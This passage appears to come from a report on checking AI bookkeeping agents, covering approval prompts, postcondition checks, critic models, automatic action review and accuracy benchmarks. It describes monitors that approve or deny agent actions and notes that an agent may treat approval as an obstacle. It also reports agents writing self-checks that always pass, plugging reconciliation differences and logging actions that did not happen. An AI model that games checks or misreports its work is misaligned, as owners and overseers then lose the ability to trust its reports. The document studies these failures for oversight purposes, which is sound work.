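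Payment limits restrict the damage from errors that get through. If the bank caps the agent's payments at $1,500 a day, the firm can send out at most $45,000 in the 30 days between monthly checks, or $10,500 between weekly ones. The cap wouldn't stop a $1,240.50 payment to the wrong Northgate, but it would limit the loss if the agent started paying the same bills repeatedly. GAO similarly advises managers who can't put a preventive control in place to strengthen the later checks and carry them out sooner.

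A firm can also hold only the doubtful items for human review. COSO describes an AI agent that posts a reconciliation entry automatically if its confidence in the match is above a tested threshold and no policy exception applies. A person reviews the rest. This saves time, but an agent that chose the wrong Northgate with high confidence could still post the entry.

A person has to check some actions before the final click, as supporters of approval recommend, because a later check may come too late. A tax return has a deadline, and an email can't be reliably recalled once the agent sends it. The person can still use independent records for this check.

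## The case for automatic checks and for bypassing the screen

Approval prompts and monthly reconciliations both depend on a person who reads carefully every time. Supporters of automatic checks think people are too slow and inattentive for this, and that software should do most of the checking and pass only the exceptions to a person. Some would also have the agent bypass the screen, because it can't press the wrong button if it sends a bill to the accounting program through an imported file, typed commands or a connection built for software.

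The best evidence that software can check an agent's actions better than people can comes from programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers supervised the company's coding agent. Partway through, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while an automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. People stopped only six of the 116 commands that the automatic check let through, so having a person review those commands as well would have added little.

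But the testers worked in a practice environment and might have taken more care with their own money. A payment to the wrong Northgate looks much more ordinary than a dangerous command. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Reading the result back

A postcondition check is a test, after an action, that the software is now in the intended state. For the Northgate bill, it could work like this:

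1. **Write down the expected state.** Before the agent opens the form, a program stores the record that should exist afterwards:

```
invoice number: NS-2207
supplier:       1047 (Northgate Supplies)
invoice date:   3 November
due date:       3 December
amount:         1240.50
status:         draft
```

2. **Act.** The agent fills in the form and clicks "Save draft".
3. **Read the state back.** The program looks up NS-2207 in the saved records, not in the open form.
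4. **Compare.** The check passes only if there is exactly one such bill and every field matches.
5. **Stop on a mismatch.** If the supplier is 1082, the program halts the agent and shows the owner which field is wrong.

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, use a shorter condition for an invoice task, which requires that the row exists and has the right invoice ID and amount. They warn that checking only whether the row exists would pass a half-finished record. But their condition doesn't include the supplier, so it would pass a bill wrongly filed under Northgate Supply Co.

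Their check can also return "unknown". Some systems take a moment to show a change, so a lookup just after saving may miss it. The program can then wait and repeat the lookup, which is safe because a lookup changes nothing.

Mansoor and colleagues tested this in a simulated business system with deliberate faults. Some requests took effect but returned a timeout error, for example. An agent that repeats such a request may enter the same bill twice. One version of the agent simply tried again. The other first looked up whether the request had worked, and labelled each request so that the system could ignore a repeat. Each version did the invoice task 25 times at each fault level:

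| Faults | Runs with duplicates, no check | Runs with duplicates, with check |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 32% | 0% |
| Medium | 52% | 16% |
| High | 76% | 20% |

Both versions met the task's final conditions in at least 96% of runs, so checking only those conditions would have missed most of the duplicates. The gap in duplicates probably overstates the benefit for an ordinary agent, because the researchers had told the unchecked version to retry without looking. The agents also used direct requests instead of the screen.

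In a separate experiment on a customer-registration task, an agent without checks succeeded 58% of the time. One that checked and retried if necessary succeeded 72% of the time, and one that checked and stopped if it found a mismatch succeeded about 80% of the time. This suggests that a firm loses little by having its software stop on a mismatch and let a person decide what to do next.

A check also needs good evidence. *VLAA-GUI* (2026) accepts a new file, a success message or a changed window title as evidence that a save worked, so a false "Saved" message could pass. *TutorialGUI* (2026) is stricter. It tells its checking model not to trust the agent's claims of completion, and direct file checks override screenshots. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) describes software that distinguishes delivering a click from achieving its purpose. The software waits briefly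 before taking a new screenshot, which reduces the risk of acting on an old view, and later reads the saved file from disk.

Getting the expected values for a check is harder. *ComponentBench* (2026), a test suite for agents, includes a task in which the agent must filter a table of invoices to show late payments in euros. The check passes only if the agent has filtered the Invoices table, not the similar Orders or Payouts tables beside it, and has pressed that table's "Apply" button. The designers could write such an exact check because they had chosen the answer.

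A firm has no ready-made list of correct values to check the agent's entries against for next month's bills. If the agent reads the bill and also writes the expected record, a misread $1,420.50 will appear in both places and pass the check. If the owner types in every expected value, they have done most of the data entry. The check saves the most work when the firm already has the values in another form, such as an order on file or an electronic invoice that software can read without interpreting a picture.

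### Fixed rules

Fixed rules don't need expected values for each bill. The firm sets them once, and software applies them to everything the agent enters:

| Rule | What it stops | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Hold any bill over $1,500 | A misplaced decimal point that turns the amount into $12,405.00 | $1,420.50 |
| Pay only accounts on an approved list | A payment to a new account named in a fraudulent email | Northgate Supply Co., if the firm already pays it |
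| Reject a repeated supplier and invoice number | The same bill entered twice | The same bill entered once under each Northgate |
| For 30-day suppliers, require a due date 30 days after the invoice date | Today's date left in the invoice-date box | Two dates that are both a week late |

The firm can tighten most of these rules, but doing so would cause more false alarms. Comparing invoice numbers and amounts regardless of supplier would catch a bill entered under both Northgates and would rarely flag a correct one. Lowering the amount limit to $1,000 would be less worthwhile, because the firm's 15 bills average about $1,224 and the owner could end up reviewing many of them, as with approval prompts.

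These rules belong in the accounting program, the bank's settings or the software around the model, because a model can fail to apply a rule that exists only in its instructions, or apply it wrongly.

### A second model as critic

A critic model is a second AI model that judges the agent's proposed action or finished work. Unlike a fixed rule, it can respond to a situation that nobody anticipated. *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents*, from June 2026, describes one that intervenes before each action:

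1. The critic compares the last two screenshots and updates a short summary of what the agent has achieved and where it has failed.
2. The agent reads the summary and proposes its next action, such as a click at a particular point.
3. The software draws a red X on the screenshot at that point.
4. The critic identifies what lies under the X, predicts what the click will do and judges whether that serves the user's instruction.
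5. If the critic approves, the click goes ahead. Otherwise, the critic explains the error and the agent revises its action.

The X makes the critic less dependent on the agent's own description. In one example, an agent described its next action as a click on the "Sales" menu, but its coordinates pointed to the "Catalog" icon next to it. An earlier critic approved the click based on the description, while the new one detected the mismatch. It could plausibly catch an agent that describes a click on "Save draft" but is about to hit "Save and pay".

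To get enough wrong actions to train the critic, the researchers had an AI model replace correct actions in recordings of successful runs with plausible mistakes of 12 kinds. These included clicking just beside a button, typing before selecting a field, choosing "Sign Up" instead of "Log In" and declaring a task finished too early. They trained the critic on 16,000 correct actions, 16,000 wrong ones and 20,000 examples of keeping the summary. In 30% of the samples for judging actions, they hid the agent's stated intention so that the critic had to rely on the picture.

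Some of these examples may be mislabelled. Another AI model filtered the invented mistakes, and when three of the paper's authors checked 50 examples, their majority verdict agreed with the filter 76.6% of the time.

The critic raised the average success rate of Google's Gemini 3 Flash across web, phone and desktop tests from 41.4% to 50.4%, and that of the open model Qwen3-VL-32B from 31.0% to 38.3%. Several other critics in the comparison either had no effect on Gemini's success rate or lowered it.

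Much of the gain seems to have come from better memory rather than from stopping bad clicks. On the web tasks, Gemini succeeded 30.5% of the time without help, 42.9% with the summary alone, 35.1% with only its actions judged, and 45.5% with both. A stronger agent that already keeps track of its work might gain less.

The critic also slows the agent down. With Qwen on the web tasks, the average step took 17.4 seconds instead of 8.2, which would add about three minutes to a bill that takes 20 steps. The delay hardly matters if the agent runs overnight. Even with the critic, Gemini failed about half the tasks, so a firm couldn't treat the critic's approval as proof that a bill was right.

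### Automatic review in commercial products

OpenAI uses a similar idea to replace some approval prompts. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that approves or denies actions outside the main agent's normal limits. The roles are separate because an agent trained to finish a task may treat an approval prompt as another obstacle.

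Trębacz and colleagues illustrate use inside OpenAI with 10,000 actions, 720 of which would have interrupted a user under manual approval. The reviewing agent approved 713 of these and denied seven. After four of the denials, the main agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. In tests with invented cases of overreach, such as irreversible operations and unintended data transfers, the reviewer denied 90.3%. They caution that the reviewer can be misled and offers no guarantee.

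For the internal safety test described earlier, OpenAI also reports scores with automatic review switched on. Lower is better:

| Model | Without automatic review | With automatic review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |

Review removed about four-fifths of the bad outcomes for the older model but only a quarter for the newer one, Astra. Perhaps the few errors Astra still makes are also hard for a reviewing model to detect. With rates this low, the difference could also be partly due to chance.

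These scores measure harmful outcomes, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives unauthorised transactions, data loss and excessive access as examples. They don't measure bookkeeping accuracy, so a 1.8% score doesn't mean that 98.2% of a firm's bills will be right.

The reviewer may not check every important click either. According to a May 2026 version of *Auto-review*, OpenAI's documentation for its coding agent Codex, the reviewer runs only when an action would otherwise need approval, such as opening a new website. Once the agent has access to the accounting site, a click on "Save and pay" might not trigger a review. According to the same documentation, the agent asks the user, not the reviewer, for permission to operate a desktop application.

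Small firms will increasingly find such checks turned on by default. In October, Anthropic announced that its version would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In the coding product, the system returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic's published test results are for the coding product, so they may not apply to an agent using an accounting program.

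### Going around the screen

Many programs offer an application programming interface (API), a set of requests that other software can send. Through an API, the agent could submit the Northgate bill as a list of named values, with 1047 as the supplier and 1240.50 as the amount. The agent then can't miss a button or select the invoice-date box when entering the due date, though it can still label the dates wrongly. A file import works in much the same way, with one row for each bill.

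Typed commands are another route, and Zhou and colleagues compared them with the screen on the same 440 desktop tasks. The tasks covered 18 applications, and both kinds of agent had the same goals, starting files and final checks. The screen agents could only click, drag, scroll and type. The command agents had to use a supplied set of commands for each application and couldn't edit the files directly. The best agent of each kind scored:

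| Agent | All 440 tasks | 36 spreadsheet tasks | 17 web tasks | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, screen | 59.1% | 61.1% | 88.2% | 456 seconds |
| GPT-5.5, original commands | 48.2% | 47.2% | 35.3% | 188 seconds |
| GPT-5.5, repaired commands | 69.3% | 41.7% | 35.3% | 163 seconds |

With the original commands, the agent using the screen did better than the one using commands, despite running on the older model. When GPT-5.4 itself used commands, it completed only 24.3% of the tasks.

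Zhou and colleagues classified 80 failed command runs by hand and traced 93.8% of them to gaps in what the commands could do, such as a missing operation or a command that didn't behave as documented. In one task, the agent had to add four chapter labels to an audiobook in Audacity. Every screen agent did this through the program's menus, but the commands couldn't reliably create the labels. Across the benchmark, the original commands could satisfy only 37.6% of the individual checks.

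The researchers then repaired the commands, which produced the 69.3% in the table. This is an upper estimate of what better commands could achieve, because the researchers knew what the final checks would test while they made the repairs. A company that buys an agent wouldn't know this.

Commands worked best for tasks with a regular structure. In one task, agents had to build a four-page diagram with named pages, labelled shapes and connecting lines. The command agents created these directly, while the screen agents ran out of steps partway through. Entering 15 bills with the same fields has a similar structure.

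Yet the spreadsheet and web tasks are the closest to office bookkeeping, and the screen agent still did better on both after the repairs. The groups are small, and a vendor's own accounting API may be more complete than the commands in this experiment. Before switching, a firm should check that the API can do everything the firm needs, including attaching the supplier's document and saving a bill as a draft.

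### Shared misreadings, fast mistakes and unforeseen errors

A critic that reads the same screen as the agent may misread it in the same way. If a poor scan makes $1,240.50 look like $1,420.50, two models may agree on the wrong amount. Using models from different developers could help, but both would still be reading the same poor scan.

A better solution is to give the checker different evidence. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a checking model that can take a new screenshot, search the agent's log, and read saved files and databases. If the screen shows the right text but not whether the program has saved it, the checker can open the file to find out. It still couldn't tell that the agent had misread a bill unless it could also consult another source, such as the order.

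Much old software has no direct connection, and where one exists, it can write many wrong records quickly. An agent working through the screen might swap the two dates on one bill, but an import file with the date columns swapped gets all 15 bills wrong in a second. Checking the number of bills and their dollar total wouldn't catch the error, because neither changes. The firm can limit the damage by importing one bill first, checking the saved record against the supplier's document and then importing the rest as drafts.

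Fixed rules catch only the errors that someone foresaw. After one payment to the wrong Northgate, the owner can add a rule that holds every bill from either company, but by then the first payment has gone out. A critic may notice some unforeseen errors earlier. It would still have trouble with the paper bought for resale, and using an API would not prevent that error, because the API accepts both "Supplies" and "Stock".

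Someone also has to build and maintain the checks. Mansoor and colleagues acknowledge that software can't work out the right condition from a request alone, so a person who knows the task has to write it. A firm of three or four people may have nobody with the time or skill to do that. Such a firm will mostly depend on what its accounting program and bank already offer, such as duplicate warnings and restrictions on who can receive payments.

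## How often agents get financial and reporting work wrong

How much checking a firm needs depends heavily on how often its agent is wrong. The main studies of AI agents in finance test tasks such as closing a month's accounts, which are harder than entering a supplier bill. With one small exception, they also let the agent use files or direct commands instead of clicking. Their results therefore reflect accounting judgement more than misclicks, and they don't measure how often an agent enters a supplier bill wrongly through an accounting program's screen.

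### A year of monthly closes

To close the books each month, a bookkeeper enters whatever is missing, reconciles the balances and settles the figures from which the next month will start. In 2025, Penrose Labs, a group of AI researchers in New York, tested whether models could do this for a year of data from a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue. It compared the results with an accountant's version of the same books. *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (Public Accountant, 2025) reports that the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's after the first month. Later in the year, they were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. The article describes models working from the company's financial data and doesn't mention them operating software through the screen.

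The models put some transactions in the wrong category and recorded others before understanding the source data. They had trouble undoing these mistakes, then stopped trying to correct the books and added new errors.

An early error lasts because each month's closing balances become the next month's opening balances. If an agent files Northgate's $1,240.50 bill under the wrong category in January, that category's year-to-date total will be wrong in every later month. If the agent also looks at January to decide where February's bill belongs, it may repeat the error, and after 12 such bills the category would be off by $14,886. Correcting each month's errors before the next month starts prevents both problems.

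The models in the Penrose test are now more than a year old. Newer models do better at accounting in general, but the test of month-end work described next covers only a single month-end for each company, so it doesn't measure whether they still drift over a year.

### Month-end work at ten invented companies

In July 2026, Mercor, which makes tests and training data for AI, and the finance-software company Ramp published a much broader test. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes 160 tasks at 10 invented companies. Accounting experts with a median of 11 years' experience wrote and solved the tasks and planted contradictions in the companies' records. An agent received a short request, such as to reconcile an account or post supplier bills, and had to find the seven or eight relevant files itself. It had tools for reading files, running code and using accounting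 software, but didn't work through a screen.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 56.4%, with partial credit allowed on each task. Experts wrote about 14 yes-or-no criteria per task, and Fable 5 typically missed about six of them.

Fully correct answers were much rarer. Each model attempted every task eight times. No model solved more than 21.5% of the tasks even once, and none solved more than 2.6% in all eight attempts. On 93 of the 160 tasks, no model produced a fully correct answer.

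Agents would probably do better in an ordinary month than these numbers suggest, because Benchek and colleagues chose tasks on which three leading models had scored poorly. They also left out tasks in which the agent would need to ask someone a question. An AI model graded the answers, but it agreed with human experts on 97.1% of the criteria in a check, so grading errors can't explain much of the gap.

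Scores have since risen. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists Gemini 4 Argon at 71.5%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 70.7% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 70.4%. The test now has 100 tasks and slightly different scoring, so these scores aren't exactly comparable with the earlier 56.4%. Each task has nearly 15 criteria, and the leading model still misses about four of them on average. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* reports that the best models fully complete only a small share of tasks on the first try.

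Accuracy also depends on spending, so a firm that buys a cheap plan may not get the accuracy reported in headlines. In the July test, Fable 5 met 11.8% of the criteria when the researchers capped its spending at $1 per task. With a $50 cap, it met 55.2% and spent $32.36 on average. Muse Spark 1.1 came within four percentage points of that score for $5.25.

The researchers classified 74 failures by the three best models. None came from using a tool wrongly, and about seven in ten came from faulty reasoning. Usually the agent found the right documents but drew the wrong conclusion from them. In one task, Fable 5 treated a program director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. *Introducing the AI Productivity Index for Accounting* (Kern, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes another common failure, in which a model correctly identifies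 a discrepancy but leaves it out of the final entry.

### Choosing a category

These tasks include choosing a category for every bill. In *Beyond the Hype*, Hapke, Pu and colleagues gave 19 general-purpose models 17,792 real transactions to classify, and none exceeded 73% accuracy. The models answered written prompts and didn't operate any software. Digits, the accounting-software company behind both this study and a later one, reported 81% accuracy for the best model in the later test and 87% after adding skills and tools. At 87%, a firm with 15 bills a month would have about two in the wrong category.

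A firm might do better than this. Digits sells a competing system, so it benefits when general models score low. A bank transaction also often contains less information than a supplier's bill, which lists what the firm bought. People get categories wrong too, and Hapke and colleagues found that general models were already approaching human performance on basic accounting tasks.

DualEntry, another accounting-software vendor, reports scores above 90% for structured tasks but 50–62% for complex workflows in *Claude Opus 4.7 Dethrones GPT-5.4 on Accounting AI Benchmark*. In the company's earlier test of 19 models on 101 accounting workflows, the best model was 77.3% accurate, according to Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*.

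All these scores are for models working alone. Public Accountant also describes a Stanford–MIT study of accountants who used AI bookkeeping tools. They closed their monthly books 7.5 days sooner on average, with no drop in quality.

### Building financial spreadsheets

A small firm may also ask an agent for a cash forecast or a loan schedule. In *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) had agents build 101 such workbooks from instructions and raw inputs. A workbook counted as accurate only if the agent answered every question about it correctly. The top agents solved most of the easy tasks, but the best one solved only 59% of those rated medium or harder, and 45% of the hardest group.

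These agents worked on files, through code, Excel add-ins or the AI companies' own chat products. Poeltl and colleagues label the chat products "GUI" (graphical user interface), but the label refers to how a person reaches the agent, and the agents weren't tested on clicking.

The researchers looked for the cause of every inaccurate workbook. The 12 agents built on Claude and GPT models, which they call the frontier agents, failed for different reasons from the rest:

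| Main cause | Claude and GPT agents | Other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Misread instructions or poor professional judgement | 85% | 52% |
| Errors in building or delivering the workbook | 13% | 47% |

In a payroll task with a bi-weekly schedule, an agent paid the full monthly salary twice a month. An employee who earns $4,000 a month would be paid $8,000. In another task, an agent used simple interest when the instructions asked for the Canadian method of compounding. Canadian mortgages normally compound twice a year, so a $100,000 loan at 6% accrues $6,090 in interest in the first year if the borrower repays nothing, compared with $6,000 under simple interest. Someone would probably notice the doubled salary, but the $90 difference in interest is easy to miss.

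Errors of judgement often involve comparing figures that measure different things. One agent compared a gross profit that included other income with a budget figure that excluded it. The most elaborate example was a daily forecast covering ten years. Asked for the change in cash, which was 26.4 million, seven agents gave a balance of 933.6 million instead, although the forecast contained both figures. Only one agent answered all 130 questions about the forecast correctly.

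As with misclicks, stronger models make far fewer technical errors when building a workbook, but Poeltl and colleagues found no similar drop in misreadings or errors of judgement. A reviewer is therefore less likely to find a broken formula and more likely to find a tidy workbook that doesn't do what was asked.

The checks that agents add to their own workbooks don't help much to catch errors. In one workbook, GPT-6 Astra set each forecast to the average of the past five years, then checked that the forecast lay between the lowest and highest of those years, which is always true of an average. In another, Grok 4.6 added a master flag that counted cells containing "FAIL" but ignored cells with error messages, so it could show "OK" while a check was broken.

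### The one test through a screen

A small experiment by Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *FinancialAuditBench*, is the exception to all this work with files and commands. They created records for six fictional companies and had agents complete audit workpapers, the spreadsheets in which auditors document what they tested and concluded.

In the main test, the agents worked only through typed commands. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing every check on 69.2% of attempts. It passed all eight attempts on 44.4% of the 45 tasks. Averaged across models, agents passed every check on 68% of attempts at the accounts-payable workpapers, which cover what a company owes its suppliers, but on only 4% of attempts at the accounts-receivable workpapers, which cover what customers owe the company.

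For the screen test, the researchers took the eight workpapers of one company and told ChatGPT's desktop app to complete them mainly with the mouse and keyboard. They compared it with the same model, GPT-6 Astra, using typed commands:

| | Screen | Typed commands |
|---|---|---|
| Passed every check | 50.00% | 54.69% |
| Average share of checks passed | 92.84% | 93.58% |
| Time for all eight workpapers | 283 minutes | 65 minutes |

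The agent working through the screen did almost as well but took more than four times as long. However, the 50% success rate comes from only eight workpapers, four of them successful, and is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 16% to 84%. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether clicking adds errors. The desktop app also used its own built-in instructions, so the screen wasn't the only difference.

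Reasoning effort, a setting that many users never change, had a clearer effect. Across all 45 tasks, GPT-6 Astra using typed commands passed every check on 23.6% of attempts at the lowest setting and 71.1% at the highest, which cost about six times as much.

These tests mostly don't involve the screen, but an agent that clicks through a form still has to choose the supplier, the period and the category. It will probably make the same errors of judgement as an agent that works with files, along with some misclicks. In two of the studies, changing the software around the model made little difference to accuracy. A system designed for accounting added an average of 1.2 points in the study by Benchek and colleagues, and numerical accuracy in the spreadsheet tests was largely stable across commercial products. One advantage of screen work is that an accounting program may reject an entry that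 doesn't balance, while a spreadsheet will usually accept it.

These failure rates count whole tasks, so they don't measure the share of a firm's bills that will be wrong. A single workpaper or month-end task involves many files and decisions, and one mistake is enough to fail it. On short office tasks done through screenshots, the leading agents were close to perfect. A current agent will probably copy an amount correctly almost every time and make most of its errors in categories, periods and reconciliations.

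Huang and colleagues also found habits that would matter in a small firm. Agents sometimes checked receivables against a client-prepared report instead of the bank statement. When evidence for a procedure was missing, some did the work with whatever they had rather than leaving the item open. Others looked only in the most obvious document before concluding that the information didn't exist.

Having another agent review the work helped, but the improvement varied widely by model. Ten models were given the same set of finished workpapers, of which 28.9% passed every check before review. After corrections by Claude Opus 5.5, 62.2% passed, compared with 33.3% after corrections by GPT-6 Astra. Some workpapers got worse after review.

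### Pricing errors in money

All of these scores count trivial and ruinous errors equally. In *Priced, not passed*, a November study of synthetic Brazilian tax and accounting records, Theodoro and Theodoro (2026) put a price on errors instead. They created a full year of invoices, journals, scanned documents and tax filings for each fictional company, then planted errors for agents to find. The agents therefore acted as auditors rather than as bookkeepers, and they searched the records through software tools without using a screen.

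The cost of an agent's audit is

total cost = the expected cost of each error it missed + R$250 × the number of false alarms

The R$250 (250 Brazilian reais) is the cost of the professional time wasted on each false alarm. The cost of a missed error is based on Brazilian law and depends on the type of error. For one group of errors, it is the amount in question plus a 75% fine, multiplied by an assumed chance that the tax authority notices. If that chance is 15%, missing a R$10,000 error costs 0.15 × 1.75 × 10,000 = R$2,625. At 5% it costs R$875, and at 40% it costs R$7,000.

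Theodoro and Theodoro compared the agents with fixed rules, which look for things like duplicate postings and totals that don't add up. In their second experiment, even the best agent, which started with the findings of a basic set of rules, cost more than a stronger set of rules alone:

| Quality of the scanned documents | Strong fixed rules | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | R$108 | R$5,699 |
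| Slightly degraded | R$1,858 | R$6,447 |
| Noisy | R$4,937 | R$5,986 |

A third experiment, with 60 companies, added an agent to the strong rules. The agent found nine more real errors and raised 123 false alarms. The combination was R$679 cheaper per company on average than the rules alone, although the difference could be due to chance, and it was more expensive for 45 of the 54 companies where the costs differed. The figures imply that the nine real findings saved about R$71,500 in total, while the false alarms cost R$30,750. The owner has to decide whether an occasional large saving justifies a lot of wasted time, and a pass rate would not show that trade-off.

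The cheaper arrangement was to have the AI model transcribe each scanned page and then check the transcriptions for errors with the fixed rules. It did better than the combination of rules and agent for 54 companies and worse for none. But when the researchers changed the date format on delivery stamps, the rules missed all 15 errors that depended on it, while an agent found all 15.

The study is weak evidence on its own. Theodoro and Theodoro describe none of their results as confirmatory, and they retracted some earlier claims about reading scans when these failed to replicate. In the first experiment, agents could open a file that revealed what kinds of errors to look for. The third experiment failed one of its validity checks. The method is still sensible for a small firm, which cares about what its agent's mistakes will cost rather than how many requirements the agent met.

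### Why financial errors stay hidden

One task in *APEX-Accounting* shows how reconciling two records can miss an error. Law firms sometimes pay costs on a client's behalf and recover them later, so they should record these costs as an asset. An agent running on Muse Spark 1.1 had to compare one firm's list of these costs with the matching account in its books. Both showed $0.00, and the agent reported that they agreed and that the books needed no dollar adjustment. But both left out $23,500 in contract lawyers' fees that belonged in the account, which someone had recorded as an ordinary expense.

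A duplicate entry can look as normal as the paper for resale filed under "Supplies". If the agent enters Northgate's bill once under each Northgate in the supplier list, both entries have a real supplier and a believable amount, and the firm appears to owe $1,240.50 more than it does. The firm may not notice until it has paid the bill twice.

A plugged difference is an entry made only to force two records to agree. Suppose the books show $18,364.20 in payments and the bank shows $18,544.20. An agent told to reconcile them could add $180 to "Miscellaneous expenses". The totals would then match, but the owner would lose the clue that one bill was paid at $1,420.50 instead of $1,240.50. Huang and colleagues saw a tendency in audit work to fill in an answer rather than leave an item open, which makes this a realistic worry.

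An entry recorded in the wrong accounting period has the right amount, supplier and category. Theodoro and Theodoro count this among the errors that require judgement, along with personal spending recorded as a business expense. Their basic rules found none of the errors in that group.

Such an error can put a cost in the wrong financial year. Suppose Northgate bills the firm $1,240.50 on 18 December for paper that the office used that month. The agent enters the bill on 4 January and leaves 4 January as the invoice date. Because the firm's year ended on 31 December, the cost is recorded in the new year instead of the old one.

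The firm has a bank loan. Its terms require a current ratio of at least 1.25, which means that cash, stock and other short-term assets must be at least 1.25 times what the firm owes within a year. The year-end figures now look like this:

| | Correct | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Profit for the year | $58,759.50 | $60,000.00 |
| Short-term assets | $50,000.00 | $50,000.00 |
| Short-term debts | $40,500.00 | $39,259.50 |
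| Current ratio | 1.23 | 1.27 |

The tax return uses the same profit figure. At a tax rate of 25%, the firm pays about $310 too much this year and, if the rate stays the same, gets it back next year when it deducts the cost. The report to the bank is more serious because the owner has stated that the firm met the terms of its loan when it had broken them. Under many loan agreements, a breach lets the lender demand early repayment.

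The error produces none of the usual signs of trouble. The firm pays Northgate in January, and the books and the bank statement both show a January payment of the right amount. The owner who signs the report sees four totals but not the dates of individual bills. Northgate's December statement would reveal the error, but only if someone compares it with the books before the report goes out. The wrong date would be harmless at a firm that records costs only when it pays them, because that firm would have put this bill in January anyway.

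## How well people catch agents' errors

In experiments, people have usually caught fewer than 80% of an agent's errors, the share assumed in earlier calculations. They have also often felt confident about work that was wrong.

### A log that disagreed with the cart

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of people checking the work of Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype with editable plans and approval prompts. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with AI agents.

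The researchers began by having participants run three jobs at the same time. People could edit the agent's plan, take over its browser or try again, so the results measure the person and the agent together:

| Job | Completed attempts | Wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Put a pizza in an online cart | 9 | 1 |
| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

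The participant with the wrong cart had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The agent's log listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. An owner would make the same mistake by believing "Bill saved" in the agent's report without opening the list of saved bills.

The aquarium job failed mostly because the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. This happened to six participants. Only three of them noticed, and none of the three worked out the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although state residents pay a different price. Two participants noticed this, one because the agent brought it up and the other because they happened to be watching.

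Participants also accepted problems they had noticed. One saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and decided to trust it anyway. Another received five of the six tuna recipes and thought that was probably good enough. A missing recipe may not matter to someone planning dinner, but a missing supplier bill makes a firm's accounts wrong.

### Three kinds of summary

Participants found the agent's log long and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried replacing it with three kinds of summary, which they made by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A citation summary explained the answer in a short text, with phrases linked to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made.

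Participants then judged finished answers, some of them wrong:

| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because an agent can follow a sensible process and still get a detail wrong. For the Northgate bill, the flowchart would show the agent opening the form, choosing a supplier, entering the amount and saving a draft. Those steps would be right even if the agent chose the wrong supplier, Northgate Supply Co.

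The specification's higher score may be partly due to other factors. Each summary came with its own three tasks, and the flowchart's tasks may have been harder. People also spent longer with the specification and went back to the full log more often.

### More confidence without more errors caught

For the last study, the researchers built a new display around the specification. It kept the full log, highlighted the relevant parts and linked each requirement to its evidence. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong.

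People judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the ordinary display and 37 of 48 with the new one. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the gain came from accepting two more right answers.

When people caught an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display, compared with 271 with the ordinary one. Their confidence when they missed an error rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

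Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report these differences as effect sizes, which compare a difference with the normal spread of the results. The measure they use is Hedges' *g*:

*g* ≈ (average with the new display − average with the ordinary display) ÷ standard deviation

The time to catch an error fell by about 41 seconds, and the standard deviation was about 62 seconds. Dividing the change by the standard deviation gives an effect size of −0.67, or −0.65 after correcting for the small sample. By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

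| Measure | *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time to catch an error | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when missing an error | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

With only 12 people, the intervals are very wide. The new display might speed up error-finding a lot or slow it down slightly, and it might improve accuracy by a useful amount or reduce it. The interval for the rise in false confidence only just excludes zero, and the estimate is based on about 11 missed errors with each display.

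A plausible reason for that rise is that the display put a green check mark beside every requirement recorded as met in the agent's log, even when the log was wrong. This made the agent's own claims look as if someone else had verified them. Participants could also use a browser, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference in accuracy between the displays.

### Errors that pass the software's checks

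*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment that tested people on silent errors. The researchers gave 36 people who knew Python six short coding tasks each, with an AI agent to write the code. The code was correct in two tasks, had a defect but passed the supplied tests in two, and visibly failed the tests in the other two. The researchers told participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

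People easily recognised the visible failures, but they fixed the silent defect in only 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't fix it, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five.

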